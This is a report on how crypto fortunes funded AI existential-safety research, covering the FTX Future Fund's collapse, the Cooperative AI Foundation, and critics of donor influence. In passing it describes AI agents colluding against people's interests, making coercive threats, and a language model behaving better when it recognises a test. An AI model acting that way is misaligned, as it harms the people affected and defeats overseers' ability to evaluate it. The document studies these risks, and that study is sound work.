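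Some people and projects ended up in companies, though not necessarily because of the collapse. Elicit was an obvious candidate for a company anyway, because researchers would pay for it. Of the five people who signed the Future Fund's resignation letter, Aschenbrenner went to OpenAI and Avital Balwit went to Anthropic.

The fund's regranting programme ended, and more than 100 regrantors lost their budgets at once. The people they had found outside the fund's network were the least likely to know another funder, so they may have suffered most. There is little record of what happened to them, because a student who gave up on alignment after losing a $10,000 grant, for example, would not appear in any organisation's accounts.

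This makes the table look more reassuring than it should. Excluding Anthropic and Lightcone, it gives a known outcome for five of the fund's AI grants, out of at least 76. Those five account for about 40% of the roughly $32 million that the fund gave to AI safety, because large organisations with websites are easy to follow. The table therefore provides very little information about most of the people who received grants.

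Some losses from the collapse may also be hard to see because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and interest in AI risk soared. Habryka thinks the collapse reduced activity on sites connected with effective altruism, but readers worried about AI pushed many of LessWrong's traffic figures to a peak in 2023. Research groups that lost FTX money were looking for new donors during this surge of interest, and they might have done much worse without it.

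A better study would compare researchers whose grants arrived before 11 November with those whose grants the fund had approved but not yet paid. Paperwork, which has little to do with talent or commitment, often determined who had been paid. Kettnaker and the anonymous American student had grants of almost the same size, but only one of them received the money. With the fund's payment dates and a few hundred such cases, the study could compare how many in each group were still working on AI safety several years later. It would have to allow for the fear of clawbacks, since even students who had been paid could not be sure of keeping their grants.

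## Cooperative AI research and the foundations behind it

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that still makes grants, may have passed some FTX-linked money to universities. It began in 2021 with a promise of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit that had earlier received 11.2 million of FTX's own tokens. The foundation funds research on how AI systems acting for different people can avoid destructive conflict and reach agreements.

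### When obedient AI systems fight

Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about how to divide a $100,000 inheritance, and each tells an AI agent to get as much of it as possible. An agent can settle for an equal split or fight, which costs its user $30,000 in legal fees. If only one agent fights, it wins $90,000 and its user keeps $60,000. If both fight, each wins half and its user keeps $20,000.

| | Tom's agent settles | Tom's agent fights |
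|---|---|---|
| Maya's agent settles | Maya $50,000, Tom $50,000 | Maya $10,000, Tom $60,000 |
| Maya's agent fights | Maya $60,000, Tom $10,000 | Maya $20,000, Tom $20,000 |

Maya's agent gets her $10,000 more by fighting, whatever Tom's agent does. Tom's agent faces the same choice, so both fight, and their users get $20,000 each instead of $50,000. Both agents do what their users asked, so making them more obedient would not help.

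Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agents can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose each agent settles until the other fights, then fights in every later dispute. An agent that fights first gains $10,000 once but loses $30,000 in each later dispute. It has no financial reason to fight first if the chance of another dispute after each one is at least 25%.

A binding contract also removes the incentive to fight. If both agents agree in advance to pay a $15,000 penalty for fighting, then an agent that fights leaves its user $5,000 worse off than if it hadn't, whatever the other agent does.

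But an agent that can bind itself can also make threats. Maya's agent might commit irreversibly to fighting unless Tom accepts $25,000. Tom would get at most $20,000 by resisting, so his agent should give in. If both agents make this demand at the same time, neither can back down, and both users get $20,000 again.

The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund "differential progress", meaning research that does more to help AI systems cooperate than to help them deceive or coerce. This rule is hard to apply because an agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to make more effective threats as well as better deals.

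### Where the money came from

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Nature* in May 2021. Its $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. The center changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

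The link to FTX became widely known through a *Wall Street Journal* report in February 2023, which the American Bankruptcy Institute summarised in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the charity, became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its FTT tokens for five cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into FTT and send the tokens to the charity. FTX sent 11.2 million tokens, nominally worth $11.2 million at the opening price. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020.

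Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, did not dispute that the charity had received FTT. In *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz, he said the tokens were unpaid wages and had not belonged to FTX. He added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct.

It is less certain how much of the charity's wealth came from FTT. According to CryptoPotato, the *Journal*'s unnamed sources said that most of it did and put the charity's total assets at $150 million. To supply more than half of that, the tokens would have had to bring in about $6.70 each on average, unless the charity invested the early proceeds very well. FTT traded above $20 for most of 2021 and 2022, so the claim is plausible if the charity kept some of its tokens after 2020.

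The charity also bought shares in Anthropic. It joined the company's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led, and its second in 2022, which Bankman-Fried led, according to Anthropic's announcements. The shares may matter more to its budget today than FTT does. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It later planned to spend up to $100 million in a year on grants and investments, and significantly more after that, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*. The $100 million is two thirds of what it reportedly owned in early 2023. Gains on Anthropic are the most likely explanation, though the advertisement does not name the source of the money, and Macroscopic may have found new donors.

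There is good evidence that FTX-linked tokens helped build the charity's wealth, but it is unclear which assets paid for the $15 million. The timing is consistent with FTT being the source, because the charity committed the money after its reported token sales and before it could have profited much from Anthropic. Crypto probably funded the Cooperative AI Foundation, but this has not been proven.

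### What followed the bankruptcy

When FTX failed, about $30 million of the charity's assets were stuck on the exchange. By February 2023, Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for a fraction of its value. If the sale went through, the buyer would have profited from FTX's later repayments to customers.

It is unclear whether FTX's estate ever tried to recover the donated tokens or the money from selling them. Halperin's point about wages would matter in such a case, because clawback law protects fair payment for work more than it protects gifts. The discounted purchase in 2019 was also too early to fall under the two-year rules, though it was within the time limits of some state laws.

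The Cooperative AI Foundation continued to fund research after the collapse, and ten of the 12 grants it had listed by December 2024 began in 2023 or later. Its funder had sold many of its tokens years before they became almost worthless, so the foundation's researchers had much more secure funding than those waiting for payments from the Future Fund.

### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The largest academic project to come from this money is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it $500,000, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The $3.5 million total was more than twice the Future Fund's grant to Levine's group at Cornell. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, leads the lab. It hired postdoctoral researchers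 and doctoral students, and Caspar Oesterheld, a Buterin fellow, also worked there.

The lab develops game theory for agents that differ from people in important ways. For example, someone with a copy of an AI agent can run it to see what it will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Vojtech Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what happens when one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another.

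Suppose a buyer's agent is considering a deal with a seller's agent. An honest deal earns the buyer and the seller $50 each. If the seller's agent cheats, the seller gets $100 and the buyer loses $100. A seller's agent that only wants money would cheat, so the buyer's agent refuses the deal, and both the buyer and the seller get nothing.

Now let the buyer's agent pay $5 to run a copy of the seller's agent and see its choice before deciding. Testing the seller every time cannot be a stable outcome, because the seller would always be honest and the tests would be a waste of money. Always dealing without a test is also unstable, because the seller would cheat. The agents may still end up with no deal, since a buyer's agent that is sure of being cheated gains nothing by paying for a test. But a second stable outcome is now possible, in which the buyer's agent always either tests or trusts the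 seller:

- The seller's agent cheats 5% of the time. The risk of losing $100 then costs the buyer $5 on average, exactly the price of a test.
- The buyer's agent tests half the time. Cheating then earns the seller $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $50, the same as honesty.

In this second outcome, the buyer earns $42.50 on average and the seller $50. The researchers proved more generally that if distrust of the agent being simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes better outcomes possible for both sides. They also found games where simulation makes both sides worse off. For example, an agent that needs to be unpredictable may refuse to take part if the other side can foresee its moves.

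The proofs assume that a simulation is accurate, but a language model may answer differently each time, or recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The proofs therefore show what accurate simulation could achieve, but not how to build it.

### Grants, contests and fellowships

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants for projects at 11 universities. They were worth about $3.1 million, a fifth of the original commitment. The average was about $260,000, compared with just under $150,000 in FLI's 2015 round. Some of the grants were:

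| University | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another |
| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how well AI agents cooperate |
| Washington | $293,574 | How self-interested agents develop shared norms |
| Harvard | $233,264 | Making one AI system serve a group whose members disagree |
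| Oxford | £166,370 | A postdoctoral post in a new lab on learning among several agents |
| Bonn | €172,000 | When agents learn to cooperate without being designed to |
| Cornell | $123,682 | What it means for an agent or a group to intend something |

Three of the foundation's seven current advisers led or co-led projects on the full list: Conitzer, Jakob Foerster at Oxford and Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington. Their projects received more than a third of the money. They may have become advisers only after winning their grants, and a young field has few experts to choose from. Still, the foundation funded people close to it as well as newcomers.

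The foundation also attracts researchers through competitions. In 2023 it paid for a NeurIPS contest based on Melting Pot, an existing set of simulated worlds where agents have partly conflicting goals. Entrants trained agents that had to interact with unfamiliar partners. The contest offered only $10,000 in prizes but drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

A second contest, held in 2024, used language models. Entrants wrote agents for Concordia, a simulator in which characters act and talk in ordinary language, and the organisers tested them in situations ranging from bargaining to collective action. Chandler Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents often missed chances for mutual gain, especially when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm. The models are now out of date, but the method still works for newer ones because it tests agents with unfamiliar partners and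 in unfamiliar situations.

The foundation's best-known publication is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by its research director, Lewis Hammond, and more than 40 other researchers. They used theory, experiments and real incidents to sort the dangers by the agents' incentives:

- Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but fail to achieve it together. Two driverless cars might both swerve in the same direction.
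- Conflict happens when agents have partly opposed goals, as in the inheritance dispute.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate against other people's interests, for instance by keeping prices high.

The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including hidden information and the inability to make credible promises. It does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Many of its examples, such as price fixing, would be harmful without threatening human survival, so their relevance to AI existential safety depends on an argument about much more powerful systems.

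The foundation now trains researchers on a larger scale than FLI. It chose 14 doctoral fellows for 2026, while FLI named two or three that year and then paused its programme. The foundation also held a summer school in 2026 and supports junior researchers through two outside training programmes.

### Did the funder build the field?

Research on cooperation predates the foundation. Game theorists had studied the prisoner's dilemma since the 1950s, and computer scientists had held conferences on multi-agent systems for decades. By 2017 researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford were training agents in social dilemmas. *ARCHES*, the 2020 survey of existential safety research, also covered cases in which many AI systems serve many people.

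The name and programme came from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe and seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind. According to GovAI, the paper led to the foundation's creation. Five of the paper's eight authors are now trustees or advisers at the foundation. The first NeurIPS workshop on cooperative AI also took place in 2020, before the $15 million commitment. Leading researchers had already set out what they wanted to study, so the donor did not have to invent a subject and persuade academics to take it up.

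The donor did have its own reasons for supporting them. It has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The group's members worry that powerful AI systems might threaten to cause terrible suffering to win concessions, and then carry out the threats. In its 2023 appeal, the center said donors might support such work because they care most about preventing suffering, doubt that the future will be good enough to make avoiding extinction the top priority, or think that other groups neglect the problem.

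These are a grantee's arguments, and Macroscopic describes its own aims more broadly. It also funds work on animal welfare, the welfare of AI systems, and the danger of fanatical or malevolent people gaining power. But Macroscopic and the Cooperative AI Foundation have close ties. Jesse Clifton, who wrote a research agenda on AI conflict for the Center on Long-Term Risk before the foundation existed, is now a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation. An early version of the foundation's website listed Donnelly as a prospective trustee in 2021.

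Some grants closely match this concern. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's account of recent grants, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, is developing ways to measure AI systems' ability to coerce people and to model the resulting risks. Ordinary computer science funders might well have overlooked this project. But Hatz already led a group on AI governance, so the grant did not bring her to AI from an unrelated subject.

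Most of the other projects are less distinctive. A study of how to combine conflicting preferences follows from decades of research on voting, and a project on negotiation by language models could appeal to any AI company. Researchers can do this work without sharing the funder's fear of astronomical suffering. That probably made cooperative AI easier for universities to accept, but it also means much of the research might have happened without the funder's money.

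Of the crypto-linked donors, Macroscopic arguably did the most to build a research area around a particular concern. It helped pay for a lab, university posts, contests and doctoral training, all focused on cooperation and conflict. Buterin's fellowships supported many topics, and MIRI's donors mostly paid for an agenda that its staff had already chosen. Macroscopic probably made the most difference at FOCAL. Conitzer had studied game theory for years and would have continued, but $3.5 million let him build a group around a question that had few other funders in 2021.

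That is no longer true. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a $10 million competition for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. The partners named in its announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, are respectively a philanthropy, an AI company and a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm is also supporting the competition. The foundation's report on multi-agent risks and papers from Google DeepMind and ARIA helped inspire it. By then companies were selling agents that deal with other companies' agents, so these funders had their own reasons to pay for the research.

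## Crypto money beside other funding, and the dispute over donor influence

By a rough estimate, crypto wealth supplied about two fifths of the money for AI existential safety outside companies in 2023 and about a sixth in 2025. Crypto funding more than doubled in those two years, from $41 million to $97 million, but its share fell because Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, increased its grants from about $46 million to $409 million.

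### Crypto's share, year by year

Published overviews list funders without separating crypto fortunes from others, so any estimate of crypto's yearly share has to combine several incomplete sources. For 2017, the table compares MIRI's crypto gifts with the whole field's spending, which the Centre for Effective Altruism put at about $9 million in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). There is no good total for 2018, so the range for that year uses the 2017 figure of $9 million and the $40 million that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, estimated for 2019.

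Most later figures come from two sources. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, covers 2023 and 2024. It also puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, an average of $48 million a year up to 2023, which the table uses for 2020 to 2022. The 2025 figures and 2026 forecasts come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a public funding platform.

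| Year | Share when donors gave the money | Share when charities spent it or granted it | Second share, without Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27% | – | – |
| 2018 | 3–13% | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2021 | 92% | 44% | 22% |
| 2022 | 51% | 52% | 34% |
| 2023 | 33% | 41% | 11% |
| 2024 | 12% | 18% | 7% |
| 2025 | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3% | 8% | 5% |

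These shares could easily be wrong by several percentage points, and by more in the early years. They leave out company laboratories and Macroscopic's grants before 2025. Some totals include money for other causes, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

Funding totals for 2021 depend heavily on whether a gift is counted when it is given or when it is spent. Buterin's gift to FLI was worth more than ten years of Open Philanthropy's average giving to AI safety, but FLI spent only $16.1 million that year. The overview leaves his gift out of its chart. One reader of the post assumed that FLI would spread about $300 million over ten years and give $30 million in 2024, but the updated estimate for 2024 was $5 million.

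Counting money when charities spend it better reflects what researchers experienced, but the data for 2022 have a large gap. FLI made about $185 million in grants that year to recipients who are mostly unidentified. If all of that had gone to AI existential safety, the crypto share would have been 83% instead of 52%.

The classification of Tallinn's money matters most in 2023, when treating it as non-crypto cuts the crypto share from 41% to 11%. Counting it as crypto makes most sense for the early years, before his Anthropic shares rose in value. Macroscopic also owns Anthropic shares. Without Tallinn and Macroscopic, the crypto share in 2025 would be about 5%, nearly all of it from Buterin's gift.

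The crypto share also depends on which of Tallinn's grants are counted. The overview attributes $13.2 million of AI safety grants to SFF in 2024, while Tallinn reported $51 million in grants for all causes. Using his figure raises the 2024 share from 18% to 39%.

Counting all of Anthropic's $580 million funding round similarly raises crypto's share of the money given in 2022 from 51% to 81%. FTX and its associates supplied about $500 million of that round. But a stock purchase is a poor measure of research funding.

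A better way to include companies is to estimate what their safety teams cost, as the overview did for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture. It multiplied the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computers, offices and other costs. The estimate was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Including this spending would lower the crypto share in 2023 from 41% to 31%.

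Company teams have grown a great deal since then. The overview put the full cost of an employee at Anthropic or OpenAI at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, the 500 or more people whom Arb Research counts in just one area of company safety work would cost at least $300 million a year, about three times all the crypto money in 2025. Many of these people also make products more useful, so only part of that cost belongs in a total for existential safety.

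### Who pays university researchers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and has supported university groups for years. In 2021 it promised the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $11 million over five years, more than seven times what SFF recommended for all its university groups in 2025. According to the overview, most academic groups devoted to AI safety depended on funders from the effective altruism movement, especially Open Philanthropy.

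Coefficient's biggest recent grants went elsewhere. Manifund lists $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit. Coefficient is also giving $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient finds most grantees through its own research, so a professor without contacts there may do better with a funder that holds open competitions.

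Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The average was about $370,000, two and a half times the average project grant in FLI's 2015 round. Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026. It held three competitions that year and promised decisions on two of them by the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November.

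Governments entered the field later. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for safe learning systems in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Each year's $10 million was about 1% of NSF's annual spending on computer science. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, were running AI Forge, which offered university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

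The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which collects money from several donors. In 2022, the government announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, enough for at least 500 students. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of several priorities, alongside subjects such as health and agriculture, so most of these students are unlikely to work on existential safety.

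These competitions ask for a narrower range of subjects than the crypto donors have supported:

| Funder | Subjects |
|---|---|
| NSF's programme for safe learning systems | Monitoring AI in unfamiliar conditions and finding hidden faults inside models |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness and ways to assure that systems are safe |
| Schmidt Sciences in 2026 | Trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of many interacting agents |
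| OpenAI's $10 million grant programme of 2023 | Weak supervisors training stronger models, interpretability and oversight |
| The AI companies' joint safety fund | Tests of dangerous abilities, especially hacking |

The joint fund pays universities for some of this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Morgan State University received a grant to compare how well people do cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. The University of Toronto is studying how punishment affects groups of language-model agents. The fund has spent most of its $10 million and appears to be winding down.

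Most of these lists include interpretability, as does FLI's definition of existential safety research. A student who studies what happens inside a model could therefore apply to a government, a company, Schmidt Sciences or a crypto-funded programme with much the same project. The safety of interacting agents also became a shared subject among funders when Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's competition in 2026.

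None of the competitions in the table lists agent foundations, although a broad call for alignment research might accept some of it. Several small programmes fund related theory. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for example, supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Crypto money probably matters more to agent foundations than to interpretability, even though MIRI's largest single gift in 2026 came from Moskovitz.

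The crypto donors have also paid for work that few science funders would support. Government research agencies can fund tests of AI off-switches, for example, but are unlikely to pay for an advertising campaign demanding them. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and FLI spends heavily on campaigns.

These sources also differ in how long they fund research. AI Forge pays for one year, the joint competition on interacting agents for one or two, and the Buterin doctoral fellowship for up to five. FLI has named only a few fellows each year, so most students never had this option. But when FLI paused the fellowship in 2026, students lost access to one of the few awards in the field that could cover a whole doctorate.

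By 2026, money from AI companies and their shareholders was becoming more important. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million for AI safety that year. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants or opened applications. Coefficient also invests in some AI companies, but in October it said that by default it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It wants its AI policy grants to stay independent of any financial interest in the companies affected.

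### What the critics argue

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the sociologist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety field recruits people and spreads its ideas. They treated the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums and careers advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers, and its prize competitions.

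Their introduction describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group about superintelligence, finds the forums, and chooses a career that might reduce the danger. The student takes a job building language models at a company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The community has influenced the student's opinions, job and reading, and the student may bring its ideas to colleagues who have never heard of the forums.

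Ahmed and colleagues concluded that building the community and producing research reinforce each other. As members of the community take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach people outside it. They also argued that FTX's grants in 2022 helped bring these ideas into the mainstream. By June, according to its own figures, the Future Fund had committed more to effective altruism itself than to AI, which supports this argument.

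The study is good evidence of how ideas and people move, but it does not measure a donor's effect. It examined AI safety in depth and deliberately left parallel communities, such as AI ethics, for others to study. Close networks, prizes and respected forums may be just as common in fields without rich donors. The community also survived FTX's collapse, which could mean that the money had already had its effect or that it had never been essential.

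Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who leads the research institute DAIR, made a stronger claim in December 2022. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), she argued that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems. As evidence, she pointed to recruitment at elite universities, an AI safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes that the Future Fund was to sponsor, and the rich effective altruists who had invested in Anthropic.

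Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the history of these ideas in a paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live far in the future. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements inspired the effort to build artificial general intelligence and inherited ideas from eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

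*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of a paper by Gebru and Torres, names Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin and Bankman-Fried among the donors. Gebru and Torres think the donors' wealth helped turn a set of unusual beliefs into a powerful research programme. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of systems meant to do everything.

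Later critics have taken up parts of this argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the field does not consider racism or other present harms catastrophic enough to address. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is more moderate in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", partly because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

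### Did the concern come before the money?

The dates mostly support the defenders. MIRI started in 2000, nine years before Bitcoin. Roytburg and Miller credit an academic paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. It appeared in 2016, before the crypto boom, and its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed five research problems. A system may cause damage as a side effect of its task, exploit mistakes in how people reward it, or do something dangerous while trying out new actions. It may also fail in situations unlike its training, and people may be unable to supervise it when checking every action takes too long. Much of what FLI's fellows and NSF's grantees study follows from this list, so crypto donors did not need to come up with the questions themselves.

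Concern about AI safety is older than the large crypto gifts, but wealthy private donors were important from the start. Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre in 2012, and MIRI received XRP from McCaleb in the winter of 2013–14. In 2016, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety, though they spent only about $6.6 million between them.

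Money probably had more effect on the size of the field. *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide for people who want to recruit researchers, estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time staff in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of this growth to deliberate recruitment, training and support, but may overstate their importance because it aims to encourage such work. After 2022, ChatGPT also led many people to take AI risk seriously, independently of grants.

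Critics can reasonably answer that the amount of funding affects which ideas gain influence. If a donor pays for 50 people to study one question and nobody to study another, the first will soon have more papers, more reviewers and more experts for governments to consult, even if both questions are equally old.

### How much do the donors disagree?

The donors' grants and public statements show disagreements. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's mathematics while crypto investors were giving MIRI their largest gifts. Buterin objected to FLI's campaigns. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post listing groups that needed money, named several that Open Philanthropy was not supporting, including Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety. SFF had given the Center for AI Safety $1.1 million and its political arm another $1.6 million.

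Buterin, Tallinn and Moskovitz all think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their disputes are mostly about whether mathematics, political campaigns or defensive technology is the best response. Gebru objects to the belief they share, so their disagreement over methods does not answer her complaint. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether such a broad label for a loose set of beliefs is informative. This objection is fair when the label replaces evidence about a particular donor, but it has less force against a list of the donors who support the same groups.

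The funders also now back some of the same grant rounds. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn in SFF's main round and funded $29 million of the $63.1 million in recommended grants. Both men also backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million. Its evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Habryka of Lightcone. A researcher whom these people consider unpromising now has fewer independent funders to approach than the number of funds suggests.

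Some connections reach funders outside the movement. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety programme, and his fund backs the British government's Alignment Project. These ties support the claim in *Whose Safety?* that funding networks overlap, though they don't mean that Zhang decides what Schmidt Sciences or the Alignment Project funds. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a critique by effective altruists, similarly called their movement homogeneous, hierarchical and insular.

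The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also found few new major donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause.

Funders can influence researchers even after choosing them. In October 2026 SFF publicly withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, because of public statements it found objectionable and contrary to its values. It had already paid him a speculation grant. The organisation that runs SFF's rounds has also said it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Such a rule may be sensible for a charity, but it gives applicants who depend on SFF a reason to be careful about what they say in public.

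### Had universities and governments neglected the subject?

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI and an institute at Oxford did nearly all the field's work in 2014, so some university research on the subject already existed. NSF's programme began in 2023. Defenders therefore have a good case that private donors paid for research that public funders were not yet supporting.

The case is weaker if related research counts. Computer scientists had long studied how to make systems reliable, transparent and secure, usually with public money. In the funding overview's model, academic work on AI safety was worth between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure covered only academics in the effective altruism movement, and the high one included others. Donors may have filled a gap in research on extinction but underestimated what universities already knew about making software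 safe.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes another drawback. By building their own institutions outside academia, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of its burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths. SFF's 2025 grants fit this pattern, with only 4% of the money going to university groups. Universities may have been slow to welcome the subject, but donors also made it attractive for researchers to leave.

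Governments have funded AI safety research since 2023, which suggests that it now has support beyond a few rich people. This is weak evidence that the donors were right to fund it, because they helped bring about the government funding. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of NSF's first AI safety programme, and private donors and AI companies contribute to the British fund.

### Did the money draw attention from present harms?

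Conference papers show little sign that safety research displaced ethics research. Roytburg and Miller's sample for 2020 to 2025 contains slightly more papers on ethics than on safety, although those years include the largest crypto gifts and most of Tallinn's grants. The sample comes from only 12 conferences, and researchers might have written more ethics papers without the donors, but a collapse in ethics research should have been visible.

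The donors also seem unlikely to have diverted much money directly from AI ethics. Buterin gave the other half of his Shiba Inu tokens to Covid relief in India, and much of the Future Fund's non-AI money went to work on pandemics and effective altruism. Without AI safety, the donors would probably have funded causes like these. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about "outsized resources" is harder to test, because there is no comparable total for research on present harms, which also receives public and company money.

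Attention from politicians and journalists is a more plausible loss. Ahmed and colleagues observed that policymakers in America and Europe had turned to the AI safety community for solutions. FLI's campaigns targeted these policymakers. A minister who spends time on extinction risk has less time for biased benefit systems, but might also become more willing to regulate AI in general. Publication counts can't show which effect was larger.

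Donors may also favour one kind of research without intending to. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, a paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a careful study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A Buterin fellow gets $10,000 a year for research costs, which is enough for many experiments on language models but far too little for a large trial with human volunteers, however relevant the trial might be to existential safety. A fellow who is free to choose either may therefore choose the computer experiment because of the budget.

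Gebru's other accusation, that donors helped start a race to build dangerous AI, depends much more on investments than on research grants. FTX put about 15 times as much into Anthropic as it gave to AI safety projects. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, and Macroscopic also took part. Anthropic has since become a leading AI developer, so these investors probably increased competition in the industry. Over the same years, crypto money helped fund campaigns by MIRI and FLI to stop or slow that competition.

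### Donor influence and researchers' own choices

Donor influence is hardest to judge in the most common case, when the researcher and the donor already agree. A student who fears extinction applies for a fellowship on existential safety, wins it and writes about existential safety. We would expect the same papers whether the student's own choice or the donor's influence led to them. FLI's eligibility rules for new students make this pattern almost certain.

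Mixed funding makes a donor's influence even harder to identify. FAR AI, a research nonprofit that works with academics, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a Georgetown University research centre and the AI companies' joint fund as its main supporters. If FAR AI starts a new line of research, readers cannot tell from its publications alone which of these funders influenced that decision, or whether its staff would have started the work anyway.

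Better records of grants will help only partly. Manifund's public database, Trace, covers more than 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion of AI safety funding back to 2003. Manifund warns that AI assigned most subject labels and that some totals for funders that publish no figures are guesses. For Zhang's fund, Trace lists individual grants worth only 9% of the estimated total. Even a complete list of grants would leave out applicants who got nothing.

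Some of the missing information is public for one small funding round. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. If the endorsed but unfunded projects are similar to the funded ones, researchers could follow both groups for several years and see who stayed in the field and who changed topic. The average grant was about $30,000, so the results would be of little use for judging the effect of a five-year fellowship or an endowment.
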